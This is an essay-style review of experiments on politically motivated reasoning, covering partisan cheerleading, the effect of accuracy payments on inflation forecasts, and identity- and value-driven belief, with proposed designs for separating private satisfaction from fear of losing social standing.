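Another solution is to let people set their own benchmark. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about nine issues, including climate change, policing and taxes on the rich. Each person answered questions on five of them. For each issue, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group gave their opinions without new information. Another first learned a fact, such as that NASA counted 19 of the past 20 years among the hottest on record. The third group said what their opinions would be if they learned that fact, without being told whether it was true.

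This design accounts for prior beliefs. A person with good reason to doubt that the fact matters should say in advance that it wouldn't change her mind. Someone who distrusts NASA can also discount its figure in either case, because the questions always referred to what NASA had reported.

People said the facts would change their opinions meaningfully, but those who received the facts gave almost the same opinions as those who received none. The gap between claimed and actual change was larger when the fact did not suit the person's politics, which Lilley and Wheaton take as a sign of motivated reasoning.

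A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that people may overestimate how much any number would affect them. If everyone changes half as much as they predict, someone who expects to move 0.2 points on the five-point scale will fall short by 0.1, while someone who expects to move 0.6 will fall short by 0.3. Lilley and Wheaton classified a fact as unfavourable if it was closer to the other side's typical guess, so unfavourable facts were also more surprising. People would therefore predict larger changes in response to them and fall further short. Comparing favourable and unfavourable facts that were equally surprising would show whether a motive also contributes.

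The third group later learned the true facts and gave their opinions again. They mostly reacted as they had predicted on the questions they had made predictions about. On closely related questions about the same issue, they fell short almost as much as people who had made no prediction. A week later, they had begun to fall short even on the questions they had made predictions about. Committing to a particular answer seems to have made people stick to it without making them more open to the evidence. This would make sense if they wanted to look consistent, to themselves or to the researchers.

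Many of the questions were also about what ought to happen, such as whether to raise taxes. A person can accept a figure about who pays income tax and still want the rich to pay more, so if she doesn't change her mind about the policy, she hasn't necessarily misread the figure.

### Values, money and persuasion

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked people directly about facts and gave them no new information. In January 2020, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans about migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. Some people stated only their beliefs about the facts, while others first said how far they agreed with moral statements on the same subjects.

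The moral questions made no difference on average, because people on the left and right moved in opposite directions, each group towards the beliefs typical of its own side. People were randomly assigned to answer the moral questions, so differences in earlier opinions can't explain the shift.

Two other groups had practical reasons to shift their beliefs. People in one group knew while answering that they could later give money to charities working on these issues. A person who wanted to keep her money had a reason to believe, for example, that gifts to an animal charity do little good. People in the other group knew that someone else would see their answers before deciding whether to donate. Neither the prospect of donating nor the chance to persuade made a difference to people's answers.

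Barron and colleagues suggest that deep values are a stronger motive than money. Another possibility is that the money was a weak motive in this experiment, because participants could decline to donate without an excuse. They could persuade others only by showing them a set of answers without arguments, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have expected this to convince anyone. Debaters, whose beliefs do shift, can use arguments to persuade.

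The effect of values may also arise without a motive. Asking people whether abortion is wrong may remind them of arguments they have heard from their own side, including some about the facts. Barron and colleagues suggest that the questions may work by changing what people recall. This is motivated reasoning if people recall their side's claims because they want to, but not if they recall them because they have heard them most often. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by first having everyone read an equal number of claims from each side, then testing whether the moral questions still increase disagreement.

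### Do partisans mean what they say?

Some partisans may give answers they don't believe, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. For example, a Democrat asked about the economy under Donald Trump may use the question to complain, since she faces no penalty for a wrong answer.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, tested for it by asking Americans to predict inflation over the coming year. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and about 1,000 in March 2025, after Trump had taken office. About half of the first group also took the second survey. Without any reward for accuracy, the average predictions were as follows.

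| | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Republicans | 6.0% | −2.1% |

Republicans went from expecting high inflation to expecting prices to fall, while Democrats did the opposite. Other respondents, instead of receiving a fixed $4, could earn up to $10 for accurate predictions, paid a year later. The accuracy payment reduced the gap between the two parties' distributions of predictions by about 70%, and the difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant.

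Partway through the survey, everyone also saw the same projections from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Rholes and Wabitsch used this to distinguish three explanations for partisan disagreement. If partisans are only cheerleading, their disagreement should disappear when they are paid for accuracy. If they have simply heard different news, they should still disagree when paid, but give the Federal Reserve's projections the same weight. If identity distorts their reasoning, they should weigh the projections differently even when paid. Without rewards, Democrats and Republicans seemed to learn differently from the projections, but with rewards this difference collapsed. The remaining disagreement was concentrated among people who were gloomy about the economy and whose party was out of power.

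Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the original disagreement was cheerleading. But the belief-choice formula implies that a reward can also reduce sincere bias, and an observer who sees only people's answers can't tell reduced bias from greater honesty. Rewards may also lead people to think harder or look up a forecast. Still, rewards hardly reduced wishful thinking in most of the shock and loss experiments. If political bias is as hard to reduce, greater honesty is the more likely explanation for most of the change.

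How much of the partisan divide is cheerleading may depend on the question. Rholes and Wabitsch cite work by Peterson and Iyengar, who found that paying for correct answers about topics such as climate change and unemployment reduced the divide by only a third. Perhaps people have firmer beliefs about these topics than about next year's inflation.

Thaler also paid for accuracy, but too little to discourage cheerleading. His better argument is that someone who only wanted to make a political statement would have made it in her first guess, and would have no reason to change that guess after an uninformative message. People did move their guesses towards their party's side after these messages. But someone who enjoys cheering may do it again each time she is asked, so repeating his experiment with much larger rewards would be useful.

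Robin Musolff and Guy Yanay are studying the same question with two estimation tasks that use simple signals. They asked other researchers to predict their findings (Musolff and Yanay 2025, *Politically Motivated Reasoning*) but don't appear to have published any results yet.

### Why believe something frightening?

Even if cheerleading accounts for much of what partisans say, the direction of the remaining bias is hard to explain by a desire for comfort. In Thaler's first experiment, Democrats were too ready to believe that poor children rarely escape poverty and that employers discriminate heavily against black applicants, while Republicans were too ready to believe that murder had risen. People who wanted only to feel better about the country would err in the opposite direction. In a later experiment, Thaler estimated the effects of party and good news together and found that only party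 mattered.

Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, offers a possible explanation for this that doesn't assume anyone enjoys bad news. In his model, people have a few core beliefs that they want to hold and many others that they only want to be accurate. They also want their beliefs to fit together. Someone determined to think well of a politician may therefore decide that newspapers critical of him are biased, even if she has no feelings about newspapers.

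The same reasoning applies to murder. Suppose a Republican has no evidence either way about whether Democratic policies are harmful, so she puts the chance at 50%. She thinks the chance that murder has risen is 80% if the policies are harmful and 20% if they aren't, or 50% overall. If her wish to see the other party proved wrong doubles her odds that its policies are harmful, she will put that chance at 67%. To be consistent, she must then put the chance that murder has risen at 60%. If the thought of more murders also frightens her, and this multiplies the odds of a rise by 0.8 whatever she thinks of the policies, her estimate falls to about 55%, still above the original 50%.

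So a frightening belief can coexist with a desire for comfort. It can also come from belief-based utility, if the person enjoys being on the correct side. Lilley and Wheaton model identity this way, writing utility as U(c(θ), θ), where θ is a political belief. The first term is the belief's practical value, which falls as the belief moves away from the evidence. The second is the satisfaction of believing what a good liberal or a good conservative believes. As with ego utility, the pleasure comes from the belief itself, though it depends on what the belief implies about the person and her group.

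But identity can also shape beliefs through social pressure. If a woman distorts evidence because her friends would drop her for believing the wrong thing, the belief has instrumental value. She might take no pleasure in it, and even be relieved to give it up if her friends changed their minds. Lilley and Wheaton's model doesn't separate the two motives, because people in it get utility from both holding and professing their beliefs.

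### Private satisfaction or fear of losing standing

Several of these experiments found bias even when nobody's social standing was at risk. Thaler's participants answered alone and online, and the members of Team Greece had no teammates who could reject them. This favours private satisfaction as the explanation for the bias. A defender of Kahan's theory could reply that people learn to think like their friends over many years and don't stop just because a survey is anonymous.

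Kahan's theory also implies that people who live among the other party should feel some pressure to think like their neighbours. Thaler found no sign of this. After controlling for people's own party, he found that the direction of their bias did not differ significantly between states that voted for Trump and states that voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. However, most people care more about their friends than about their state, and a Democrat in Texas may have mostly Democratic friends.

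Evidence is mixed on Kahan's prediction that skilled reasoners will be more biased. The NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* (2025) summarizes a British study of 504 people, in which those who reflected more were, if anything, less biased on political topics. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at judging politicized news, but that higher ability sometimes increased bias on particular topics. Neither pattern would show whether people distort evidence for satisfaction or for social standing, since skilled reasoners could do so for either reason.

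A more direct test would vary who is going to learn what a person believes. Researchers could tell a random third of participants that they will discuss their answers with members of their own party, another third that they will do so with members of the other party, and the rest that their answers will stay private. Before any discussion, everyone would judge the same messages in private, with a substantial reward for accuracy. If people fear losing standing, those expecting to meet their own party should be the most biased towards it, and those expecting to meet the other party might favour that party instead. If people enjoy feeling that they are on the right side, the bias should be much the same in all three groups. The researchers would need to rule out discussion of the messages themselves, because participants might otherwise prepare arguments, which Little and Nunnari have shown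 can also create bias.

Researchers could also look for facts on which the two motives conflict. Suppose a party once passed a law that worked well, but its members have since turned against the law. Evidence that the law worked reflects well on the party, but anyone who repeats it will annoy fellow members. Private pride in the party's record would make a partisan too ready to believe the evidence, while worry about her standing with other members would make her too ready to dismiss it.
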